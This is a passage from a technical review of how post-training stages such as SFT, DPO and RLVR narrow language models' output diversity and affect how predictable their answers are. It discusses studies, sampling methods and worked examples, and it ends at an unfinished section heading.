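| After DPO and RLVR (Tülu 3) | 0.5% | 1 | 9.31 |

In the first family, the case for DPO based on the single-cluster rate depends on a difference of five questions, since eight collapsed after DPO and three after SFT. Even if those three were among the eight, which is the assumption most favourable to Liu, five changes all in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The average number of groups uses more of the data, and SFT and DPO each reduced it by about 0.6. Both reductions are statistically significant, so they show that DPO narrowed the answers, but not that it did so more than SFT.

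The second family goes against the claim. SFT reduced the number of groups and the later training raised it again, so the finished model's answers were not significantly less varied than the base model's. DPO and RLVR are combined in one step here, so either could have caused the recovery.

Token entropy provides better support. Liu measured it along greedy responses from the Mistral family and found 1.18 nats for the base model, 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO. DPO accounts for about 70% of the drop. But token entropy includes uncertainty about wording, so this doesn't show that DPO had a larger effect than SFT on the answers themselves.

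The largest effect in the paper is in another model, Qwen3-14B, whose single-cluster rate was 1.0% for the base version and 28.5% for the tuned one. The average number of groups fell from 9.26 to 3.58. This shows that post-training as a whole made the answers far more alike, but not which stage was responsible, because Qwen's developers released no checkpoint from between the stages. Liu acknowledges this and still considers DPO the likely main contributor, since SFT alone never produced a rate above 1.5% in the other two families. But DPO never produced a rate above 4.0% in those families, so neither stage's effect there comes close to explaining 28.5%.

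These results are compatible with the larger SFT effect in Olmo 3. The two studies used different training recipes, and grouping responses by pairs of characters is much less sensitive to shared meaning than comparing embeddings is. Even the Zephyr model's ten responses fell into eight groups on average, which mostly reflects differences in wording. If Liu had compared the same checkpoints with embeddings, the stages might have ranked differently.

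### Where the figure of 40% comes from

Liu doesn't name the model behind the paper's headline single-cluster rate of 40% on all 790 TruthfulQA questions. It was almost certainly the tuned Qwen3-14B, because the results on the 200-question subset are identical to that model's, with a single-cluster rate of 28.5% and an average of 3.58 groups. Liu sampled at temperature 1.0, ran the model with 4-bit weights, and cut off each response at 40 tokens.

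The single-cluster rate depends heavily on that limit. In a test of Qwen3-14B on 50 questions, the rate was 32% with a limit of 40 tokens, 10% with 100 and 8% with 200. At 40 tokens the responses averaged only 27 words, which leaves little room for differences. Longer responses also share fewer character pairs even when they mean the same thing, so the fall to 8% doesn't show that the longer answers differed in meaning.

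Temperature had less effect. With five samples on each of 50 questions, the rate fell from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 42% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5. The drop from 42% to 38% is a difference of two questions. Excluding unlikely tokens made the answers slightly more alike, raising the rate on 200 questions from 28.5% to as much as 33.5%.

Qwen3-14B also had by far the highest rate of the tuned models that Liu compared in this way. LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct had a rate of 5.5%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct had a rate of 1.0%. Liu compared both with the base version of Qwen3-14B instead of their own base models, so these figures do not measure how much tuning changed either model. The rates also depend heavily on the method. Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate was 33.5% when Liu tested it with a limit of 200 tokens and grouped its responses by embeddings. Both 40% and 1% are therefore poor estimates of how often tuned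 models in general settle on one answer.

### How imitation narrows a model

SFT uses no comparisons between responses, so such comparisons can't explain a loss of variety at this stage. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) propose two causes. The model may fail to learn rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, which they call ignorance, and it may lose possibilities it learned in pretraining, which they call forgetting.

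Both follow from how SFT updates a model. Suppose the model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the training example contains the first. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that token's probability. A training step on this loss raises the first token's score in proportion to 0.6, which is 1 minus its probability, and lowers the other scores in proportion to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The most likely alternative is therefore lowered the most, even though nothing in the example marks it as wrong.

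If other examples contain the alternatives in similar contexts, their updates raise the probabilities of those alternatives, and with enough training the probabilities settle near the frequencies in the data. Forgetting occurs when a good alternative never appears in the data, so no example raises its probability. Ignorance occurs when the alternative appears too rarely for the model to learn it in a short training run. Both fit Skobelev and colleagues' earlier finding that SFT can narrow a model when examples are limited.

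Klypa and Cherednichenko tested SFT on models from several families, including three that had only been pretrained (OLMo-2-13B, Mistral-12B and Pythia-12B). They report that the range of outputs narrowed after SFT. Since those three models had never been preference-tuned, a model can lose variety without undergoing preference tuning itself.

Preference tuning may still have contributed through the training data. One of the datasets in the study was Alpaca, whose responses came from the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. The two models that supplied Think's SFT data had also been extensively post-trained. A student model that imitates such models can inherit a narrow range of answers without being trained on preference ratings. Tracing the loss of diversity to SFT therefore shows when the student's answers narrowed, but not why the responses it imitated were so similar. Training on demonstrations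 by many human writers would be a cleaner test of SFT itself.

### Chat templates

Chat assistants receive each question inside a template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the reply should begin. In *The Price of Format*, a 2025 study cited by Karouzos and colleagues, Longfei Yun and colleagues found that templates themselves reduce diversity, even at high temperatures. Models gave the most varied outputs with minimal formatting.

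Chat templates complicate comparisons between base and tuned models. If researchers give the base model a plain question and the SFT model the same question inside a template, they change both the weights and the prompt, so some of the loss of variety that appears to come from SFT may come from the template's markers. Running the SFT model on the plain question as well would separate the two effects. If its answers became varied again, that would show that the model can still produce the alternatives but has stopped producing them in the assistant format.

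The chat template is a less likely explanation for a drop in diversity between SFT and DPO, because researchers can give both checkpoints the same prompt. The template also matters little when predicting the answers of an ordinary chat assistant, which always receives it. But someone who studies the same model through plain text completion could considerably underestimate how consistent its chat answers are.

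### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but this is weak evidence that RLVR preserves diversity. Most of these models learned very little, and a model whose behaviour has barely changed will keep most of its variety. The base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems on a single try and the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for the finished Think model. On HumanEval, the base model succeeded 1.6% of the time and five of the six RL-Zero models stayed below 3%.

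The sixth model, RL-Zero-Code 3.1, is more informative. It trained on programming for longer, and its success rate on HumanEval rose to 66.5%. Taken together, its programs were about as varied as the base model's, with an embedding distance of 0.44 against 0.41. Its correct programs were more alike, at 0.07 against 0.12, although the base model seldom solved a problem often enough for that problem to be included in the comparison.

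Averages across tasks can also mislead. The RL-Zero model trained on instruction-following retained 99% of the base model's diversity, but that average includes CRUXEval, where its diversity roughly doubled. Without CRUXEval, the average is about 93%. The model rewarded for working code retained 88%, so the lower figure considerably weakens the researchers' suggestion that rewards for following instructions preserve much more variety than rewards for working code.

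The same kind of reinforcement learning, applied after SFT and DPO, raised Think's diversity by 4 points and lowered Instruct's by 5. This stage had no KL penalty, so its objective didn't favor any particular distribution over equally rewarded correct responses. Karouzos and colleagues think that removing the penalty allowed Think to recover answers that the earlier stages had suppressed.

Other research attributes more of the narrowing to RLVR. In a 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues, which Karouzos and colleagues cite, base models outperformed RLVR-trained models when each could make many attempts. Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two hard problems 10% of the time. After RLVR, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success on one attempt rises from 10% to 45%. With 50 attempts per problem, however, the base model will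 almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

Wording can become more varied even as the final answers narrow. *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), cited by Liu, found that RLVR can raise token entropy while reducing the entropy of final answers. Someone who measured only token entropy would wrongly conclude that the answers had become harder to guess.

RLVR can also narrow the answers to questions that the model never solves. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) reported that lost diversity on solved problems carries over to unsolved ones. Olmo 3's developers used a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that compares each sample's reward with the average for the same prompt. If every sample fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The narrowing must then come from training on other prompts,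 which changes weights that the model also uses for the unsolved one. Samples may therefore come to agree on a wrong answer that was never rewarded.

Olmo 3 shows a similar spread between tasks. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics lost 28% of the base model's diversity on CNN/DailyMail news summaries, and the other five RL-Zero models lost 25% to 34%. On Alpaca's general instructions, three of the six lost roughly half of the base model's diversity and the other three lost hardly any. The model trained on programming lost 44% on Alpaca, while its longer-trained successor lost only 2%. The tasks that developers rewarded are therefore a poor predictor of where a model's answers have converged.

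## Attempts to bring variety back

Attempts to restore variety can help explain why it was lost, especially when researchers change one thing at a time. If a different prompt makes a tuned model's answers vary again, training suppressed the alternatives but did not erase them. A change to the training recipe that keeps answers varied helps show which part of the usual recipe narrows them.

### Verbalized sampling

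Zhang and colleagues developed verbalized sampling to counter the narrowing they attribute to typicality bias. The method changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. The model writes a probability beside each joke, and a program can then pick one at random, weighted by those probabilities.

In the paper's example, five direct requests all produce the same joke, in which the coffee "got mugged". The verbalized list has five different jokes with stated probabilities of 0.18, 0.12, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07. These add up to 0.62, so the program must divide each by 0.62 before drawing a joke, which gives the first one a 29% chance.

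The method assumes that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke would therefore produce a stock joke, while a request for five would produce a list of different jokes, because such a list is the most typical response. Zhang and colleagues argue that also asking for each joke's probability produces a list that approximates the range of jokes the base model learned in pretraining.

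They tested this on models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt they collected 30 responses, either one per request or in lists of five. The diversity score in the table is the embedding distance as a percentage. Human raters compared pairs of responses on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Score, one at a time | Score, plain list | Score, list with probabilities | Human rating, one at a time | Human rating, plain list | Human rating, list with probabilities |
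|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling multiplied the diversity score by 1.6 for stories, 1.9 for poems and 2.1 for jokes. The paper's headline figure of a 25.7% improvement in human ratings matches the result for poems. Ratings improved by 12% for stories and 64% for jokes.

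These scores don't measure how much the lists differ from one another. The thirty responses come from six lists of five. If all six lists were identical, only 75 of the 435 possible pairs of responses would match, so the score could still be high. Someone who knew the list could then predict all five candidates, but not which one a random draw would select.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to models at different stages of post-training. It increased diversity after SFT, RLHF and RLVR, so none of these stages had removed all the alternatives. They report that it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Some of the diversity it did not recover may have been errors rather than good alternatives.

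### Whether the probabilities matter

A plain list accounts for 59% of the gain in diversity scores for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. In human ratings, it produced almost the full gain for jokes but hardly any for stories, where it raised the rating by only 0.02. People rated only 90 pairs per task, spread over the three kinds of prompt, so the smaller differences in their ratings are uncertain.

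*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared asking a model for one answer, for two, and for all the answers it could give. The researchers collected 50 answers per question from each of 18 open models, then counted the distinct answers and scored their quality from 1 to 10. Their main measure, diversity coverage, is the sum of the distinct answers' quality scores divided by the highest possible total. The table gives the results for a model picked at random for each question.

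| Request | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Liu and colleagues also tried asking for all the answers with probabilities, and found this no better than asking for the answers alone. Their lists could be much longer than five items and their models were mostly smaller, so the result doesn't directly contradict Zhang and colleagues' findings. It does weaken the claim that stating probabilities gives access to the base model's distribution. A simpler explanation for most of the gain is that the model's earlier answers are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

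The more varied answers were shorter, and their quality declined down the list. On another set of questions, Liu and colleagues found that the average length dropped from 49.3 to 17.1 when they asked for all the answers instead of one. Users may therefore not want some of the additional answers.

Other researchers have reproduced the benefit of verbalized sampling on small models. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Diversity scores for short stories rose from about 30 to 42.1 and 40.7 respectively, and quality scores from two language-model judges also rose. The comparison did not include prompts for a list without probabilities, so it doesn't show how much the probabilities contributed.

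### Why a higher temperature recovers little

Raising the temperature hardly helped in janus's early tests, though it seems a simpler remedy. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined why in 14 models. At many steps, a model gives nearly all the probability to a few acceptable tokens, and only tiny probabilities to other acceptable tokens and to tens of thousands of unsuitable ones. A higher temperature makes all the rare tokens more likely, and most of the added probability goes to the unsuitable ones because there are so many of them.

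Suppose one good answer has a probability of 98%, nine other good answers have 0.1% each, and 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1.1% equally.

| Temperature | Usual answer | Nine good alternatives together | Unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1.2 | 84% | 2.4% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 2.7% | 68% |
| 2.0 | 3% | 0.8% | 96% |

The nine alternatives combined never get much more than 3% at any temperature. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this a failure of shape calibration, meaning that too much of the probability falls on too few of the acceptable tokens.

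The problem grows with the length of the response. Banayeeanzade and colleagues consider the case where probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next and all acceptable tokens rank above all unacceptable ones. They prove that if the temperature is low enough to keep nearly every response valid, each point with more than one acceptable token at least halves the share of valid responses that the model effectively covers. After ten such points, the model effectively covers at most about 0.1% of them.

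Developers often combine a higher temperature with a cutoff that discards low-ranked tokens. This works if the acceptable tokens rank above the unsuitable ones and the cutoff falls between them. To test both conditions, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state. At each step, they kept as many top-ranked tokens as there were acceptable ones, without using information about which tokens were acceptable. With this cutoff and a suitable temperature, the model named only real states and named them all equally often. The acceptable tokens therefore ranked at the top, and ordinary cutoffs failed only because they fell in the wrong place.

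Open-ended writing is harder because acceptable and unsuitable tokens are mixed far down the ranking, which the researchers call a failure of order calibration. They labelled a token acceptable if a language-model judge approved the text that followed from it. Restricting only the first two tokens to acceptable ones raised the average embedding distance to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff. The models could thus continue from many openings that ordinary sampling almost never reached. Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not establish which stage of training makes those openings so unlikely.

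Asking for a list partly avoids the problem because each item changes the context for the next. Once the model has written one joke, for example, a different joke becomes a likely continuation.

### Keeping variety during training

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) redesigned training to separate choosing what to write about from writing well. During pretraining, they put short tags before each passage to describe features such as its topic, setting and characters, and the model learned to predict both the tags and the text. During SFT, responses also had tags, but these were excluded from the training loss, so the model learned to write responses that fitted the tags without learning to prefer the tags most common in the SFT data. When it answers a prompt, the model writes its own tags first and then the response.

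The researchers pretrained models of three sizes and measured the variety of their stories. They used another language model to label features of each story, such as its location and main character's name, and scored variety as the average entropy of those labels.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
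| After training with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Same model, answering without tags | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The tags closed 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model at the largest size, the figure the paper emphasises, and 73% and 56% at the smaller sizes. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within 1.4 percentage points of ordinary SFT at every size, so the models' variety did not come from a failure to learn. None of the models went through preference tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that tags would prevent any narrowing that preference tuning causes.

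A second experiment by Springer and colleagues isolates the effect of the training data. They fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories, with 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal proportions. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in the models' stories followed the variety in the training set. In models trained with tags, it depended much less on the training set. Because the sets were the same size and the researchers deliberately varied the range of topics, this experiment is stronger evidence than the Olmo 3 comparison that narrow SFT data narrows a model's output.

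PRISM, a method from Xu and colleagues (unrelated to the contested-topics dataset of the same name), also depends on varied examples. The researchers collected responses from several models and selected ones that differed from one another. They also added random noise to the model's internal representation of certain special tokens, in training and when the model answered, so that different noise could lead to different responses.

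On story prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a diversity score of 30.9 after ordinary SFT. Training on the selected examples raised the score to 40.1 without noise and 41.4 with it, so most of the added variety came from the examples. The noise had a larger effect on quality, which rose from 41.8 to 51.0 on a 100-point scale. Adding noise to the ordinary SFT model only at answer time raised diversity to 33.4 but lowered quality from 43.7 to 40.5, so the model had to learn to use the noise during training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) has a similar aim but uses reinforcement learning, with explicit tokens that select different kinds of response.

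Developers can also select preference pairs that favor variety. In diverse preference optimization (DivPO), which Jack Lanchantin and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model is trained to prefer a rare, high-quality response over a common, low-quality one. This makes unusual good answers more likely regardless of what caused the original narrowing, so an increase in variety would not by itself show that ordinary preference pairs caused the narrowing.

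### Matching human variety

If a model simulates survey respondents, its answers should agree with one another about as often as people's answers do, so more variety isn't always an improvement. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on responses to three large opinion surveys. They divided each model's agreement rate by the rate among people in the same demographic group. A ratio of 1 is a match, and a higher ratio means the model varies too little.

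Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was closest to 1. Small amounts of data made that model worse, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

The correction also reduced variety in some models. On programming problems, where the researchers compared program structure instead of exact answers, two models began with more variety than human programmers and two with less. Ordinary SFT on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level.

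Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two agreement rates cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A divergence of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of at most 0.1. As a model learns the human distribution more accurately, its agreement rate must approach the human rate.

These results show that SFT can make a model's answers more varied when the training data are varied enough. They don't show whether the model recovered the variety it had lost or learned it from the human responses.

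### Hidden or lost

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuned models still have much of the base model's diversity and that a suitable prompt can bring it out. Springer and colleagues are less optimistic. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with up to 72 billion parameters, and tried asking for several stories at once or having the model brainstorm ideas first. Asking for several stories helped more, but neither method closed the gap with the base models.

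Karouzos and colleagues likewise located the narrowing in the weights after finding that suppressing a model's written reasoning restored little variety. But a prompt may still undo the effect of a change in the weights, because the weights determine how a model responds to every prompt. The failure of a few prompts doesn't prove that all others would fail.

The models trained with tags wrote much more varied stories when they were given tags. Without them, their stories were about as uniform as those of the ordinary SFT models, so a researcher who tested them only that way might conclude that training had destroyed the variety. Springer and colleagues also tried adding the tags only during SFT. At 1 billion parameters this gave a score of 7.06, compared with 6.64 for ordinary SFT and 7.67 for the full method, so the tags worked better when the model had also learned them in pretraining.

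The disagreement is partly about whether a prompt has to recover only a variety of answers or also the base model's probabilities for them. The list experiments are good evidence that tuned models can still produce many alternatives, but weaker evidence that the base model's probabilities survive. If a base model gives one answer 90% of the time, drawing equally from a list of five different answers produces more variety than the base model did, but misrepresents how often the base model gave each one. The probabilities the model states could correct this only if they were accurate, and Liu and colleagues' comparison gives little reason to think that asking for them adds much.

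For jokes and the names of states, much of the missing variety still seems to be in the model, since asking for a list or using a better sampling cutoff recovers it without any training. The evidence for longer stories is mixed. Prompts recover a substantial part of the variety, but nobody has shown whether the rest is permanently lost, consists of the base model's errors, or would return with a better prompt.

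### A small change in the request

Hidden variety means that a high agreement rate helps an outsider predict answers only to the request that produced it. Suppose a model always tells the same coffee joke when asked for one, and always writes the same five jokes, with the probabilities in Zhang and colleagues' example, when asked for a list. An outsider who knows both responses can predict the single joke every time. If a program instead draws a joke from the list using those probabilities, the outsider's best guess is right only 29% of the time, and two draws match 22% of the time. The model's weights are the same in both cases and its output is equally certain, so the unpredictability comes from the draw.

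Asking for a list of jokes may make no difference unless the user picks one at random. If the user always takes the first joke, an outsider who knows the list can still predict the choice perfectly. The outsider therefore needs to know how the user will select the final answer as well as the wording of the request, including any instructions a developer has added out of sight. Zhang and colleagues found that even adding a limit on the stated probabilities to the prompt, such as asking only for responses below 0.01, made the answers more varied. Someone who had measured the model's agreement rate without that instruction would overestimate how well they could guess its answers.

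## Predicting a model from its own earlier answers

If an outsider can run a model, or has its past answers to exactly the same prompt, higher agreement between samples means better predictions by definition. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Copying one earlier sample predicts the next one 82% of the time, and taking the majority of three samples raises this to 88%, close to the maximum of 90%. With answer probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, three samples are hardly better than one. High agreement also makes a model easier to study, because a few samples are enough to identify its usual answer.

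This holds only while the prompt, the sampling settings and the model stay the same. When users reword questions, reorder options or add documents, the outsider's samples come from a slightly different prompt than the one being answered.

### Rewording the question

When a model's probabilities are sharper, rewording a question can reduce a prediction's accuracy either less or more. Suppose a base model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time, and tuning raises each answer's probability to the seventh power and rescales. The table shows how often someone who keeps guessing "yes" is right after the wording changes.

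| Wording | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 94% |
| Reworded, "yes" still more likely | 55% | 80% |
| Reworded, "no" now more likely | 45% | 20% |

Sharpening makes a model easier to predict from its earlier answers if its most likely answer stays the same when the question is reworded, and harder to predict if that answer changes. It doesn't affect how often the most likely answer stays the same, because raising probabilities to a power never changes which answer is most likely. Real tuning may also change how sensitive a model is to wording, which only experiments can show.

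In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) compared tuned models with their base versions. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations, on topics such as euthanasia and women's rights. They then measured how much a model's answer probabilities changed between paraphrases of one question and between related questions on one topic. A score of 0 means the probabilities never changed, and a complete reversal between two options scores about 0.46.

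Base models were more consistent than their tuned versions in every comparison except one, in which Llama 3 was more consistent across paraphrases than its base model. The table shows the scores across related questions on US topics.

| Respondent | Average inconsistency | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
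| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The tuned model was perfectly consistent on women's rights and close to maximally inconsistent on euthanasia, so how well one of its answers predicts related answers depends on the topic. Consistency was higher on uncontroversial topics, and Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on them as on controversial ones.

These scores compare probabilities rather than usual answers, so they don't show that a base model is easier to predict. Suppose rewording a question moves a base model from 55% "yes" to 45%, and a tuned model from 99% to 80%. Only the base model's usual answer changes. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the standard measure on which Moore and colleagues built theirs, is 0.007 for the base model and 0.083 for the tuned one. A base model that stays close to even odds looks consistent on this measure, even though nobody can predict its answers much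 better than chance.

Most newer studies of rewording test only tuned models, so they show how well those models' answers carry over but not whether tuning helped. Their results vary with the task. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 reworded dilemmas, such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolor from the rain first. Four models put the living subject first about as often as they had with the original wording. However, individual answers could have changed in opposite directions without affecting the average, and the researchers caution that other rewordings might have an effect.

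*MemToC* (2026) found much greater sensitivity to the prompt when a tool's output conflicted with what a model had memorised. The rate at which a tuned model kept its original answer varied by 7 to 15 percentage points across three versions of the prompt. Those differences were as large as most differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the highest rate with one version and the lowest with another, so the ranking of the models also depended on the prompt.

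Training on a specific task can reduce this sensitivity, but not reliably. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) tested models with ten differently worded instructions for ranking search results. Before fine-tuning on the task, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored between 0.20 and 0.48 out of 1, depending on the wording. Fine-tuning raised its average from 0.37 to at least 0.50, but the effect on the spread between wordings varied with model size and with the instruction used in training. The scores measure ranking quality, so two wordings can score the same but produce different rankings.

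### Option order and supplied documents

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change which one a model chooses. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested this on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. They rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position, and recorded a flip if the model's choice changed between any two orders. They always took the letter with the highest probability, so none of the flips came from random sampling.

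More accurate models flipped much less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. This is partly arithmetic, because every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer. With K options and an average accuracy of A, the flip rate cannot exceed K(1 − A), so a model that is 95% accurate on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. But the correlation also held where this limit had no effect.

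Flips were most common on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. Given one question that flipped and one that did not, comparing the gaps between the leading options typically identified the one that flipped 85% of the time. An outside observer who can see the probabilities can therefore tell which answers are most likely to change when the order changes.

The result compares different questions within one model, so it doesn't show that tuning makes answers more robust by widening these gaps. In the earlier example, tuning widened a 60–40 split to 94–6, and rewording still changed the usual answer. The 41 models include both pretrained and post-trained ones, but the correlation pools them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

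Even flips can be predictable if they come from a habit, such as always picking option A. Ok and colleagues found that when a model's answers flipped, they tended to switch to the letters it favoured in general. An outsider can estimate those preferences from a small sample of other questions.

A similar problem arises when a model is given a document to use in its answer. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) followed models through post-training to see which features of a document, such as the words it shares with the question, affect how the models use it. SFT made all the models sensitive to such features in the same way. DPO usually moved them back toward where they were before SFT, but it made Llama-3.1-8B even more sensitive to shared words. The direction of DPO's effect broadly matched differences between the chosen and rejected responses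 in the preference data, and RLVR mostly preserved that direction. An outsider therefore can't predict how a model will respond to a different document just from knowing that it went through DPO.

### A default that overrides instructions

Experiments by Dierking and colleagues on cultural values also show how one-sided training can make a model's answers carry over to nearly every prompt on a value question. In one dilemma, a traveler could plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The researchers trained separate copies of each model toward each side of a value and kept all questions about work and family out of training.

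They tested the copies first with no instruction, then with instructions to favour each side. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. They also asked the model which action expressed a given side, to check whether it could still recognise that action. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1 on questions that were not in the training data. An LLM judge scored the free-form answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is fully on the trained or requested side.

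| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side with no instruction | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form answers, no instruction | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form answers, told which side to take | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The starting values of 50% and 4.00 are balanced because they average over training toward both sides. After SFT, the model picked the trained side 99% of the time on work and family questions, so it had learned to favour a value, not just particular answers. Training used only multiple-choice questions, but free-form answers also moved to the trained side.

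The model learned to favour the trained side by default before it stopped following instructions. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, nearly all its answers without an instruction favoured that side. After 48 training steps, it still took whichever side it was told to take on 27% of questions. By the end, it picked the trained side almost every time, even when told to take the other.

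This makes the model more predictable mainly to an observer who can't see the instruction. Suppose half of users ask for the individualist action and half for the collectivist one. If the model always complies, that observer predicts its action correctly half the time. If it always picks the individualist action, the observer is always right, but half of users get the opposite of what they requested. An observer who can see the instruction predicts both models perfectly, so the training doesn't improve their predictions.

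An outsider's uncertainty about the answer, A, splits as before, with the instruction, C, replacing the model's distribution: H(A) = H(A | C) + I(A; C). The first term is zero for both models, and the second is one bit for the model that complies and zero for the model that ignores the instruction. This model is therefore more predictable only because it has lost the responsiveness that made it useful.

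RLHF and DPO had similar effects. With RLHF, weakening the KL penalty from β = 0.2 to β = 0.001 raised the share of answers on the trained side from 52% to 92%. Reversing the preferred side on a quarter of the training questions made almost no difference at the weaker penalty (93%), while reversing it on 45% lowered the share to 70%. With DPO, the model almost always favoured the trained side at every β. But it still followed both instructions on more than 80% of questions at β = 2, compared with fewer than 25% at β = 0.05, so a strong default does not by itself mean that a model ignores instructions.

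Free-form answers remained easier to steer than multiple-choice ones. At one late checkpoint, the model picked the trained side's option almost every time, whichever side it was told to take. But when told to argue for the other side in its own words, it still leaned toward that other side on average, with a score of 4.89. Someone predicting these free-form answers from its multiple-choice record alone would have picked the wrong side.

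The researchers ran each configuration only once, and real post-training rarely pushes so consistently toward one value. They cite research by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, who found that instruction-tuned versions of released models were less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks. That suggests the loss also occurs in practice, though probably to a lesser extent.

### Predicting decisions from an inferred belief

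A model can also be predictable because it responds to instructions in a regular way. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether one number, which Smolin and Wilder interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict its responses to different prompts about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Nine models answered 16 prompts about every case. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out.

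The researchers first estimated how a model's response to each prompt depends on its belief, z, which ranges from 0 to 1. For a new case, they inferred z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. In one version, the prompt sets a threshold τ above which the model should act, and the log odds that it acts are

a + k [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(z) = log(z/(1 − z)), a is a general tendency to act, and k measures how sharply the model responds to the gap between belief and threshold. Suppose a is zero, the belief is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2. The odds of acting are then 4 to the power k. At k = 3 the model acts 98% of the time, and at k = 0.5 only 67% of the time. The same belief therefore gives a much better prediction for a model that responds sharply.

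For the most capable models, the predictions ranked two cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other responses combined. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

Smolin and Wilder then withheld a whole setting, or one of three ways of presenting the decision: as a probability threshold, as costs for different errors, or as a bet. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate even when both the setting and the presentation were new, but accuracy fell considerably for weaker models. Predicting the more capable models required less information about the particular setting, partly because they made similar decisions across equivalent presentations.

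The trend doesn't show that preference tuning made the models predictable. The study ranks models by a general capability index and doesn't compare any of them with its base version. The models differ in size, data and post-training, any of which could explain the trend. The researchers also kept only cases in which they could read all 16 responses, which removed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases and may have hidden some of its least regular behaviour.

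A model's written reasoning varies randomly between runs on the same case, which limits how well its answers can be predicted. For two models, the researchers generated several reasoning texts per case and sampled several probability estimates after each text. About half of the variation between estimates for the same case came from differences between the reasoning texts. An outsider who had seen other answers based on the same reasoning usually predicted better than one who had seen answers based on different reasoning.

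### Consistent but wrong answers

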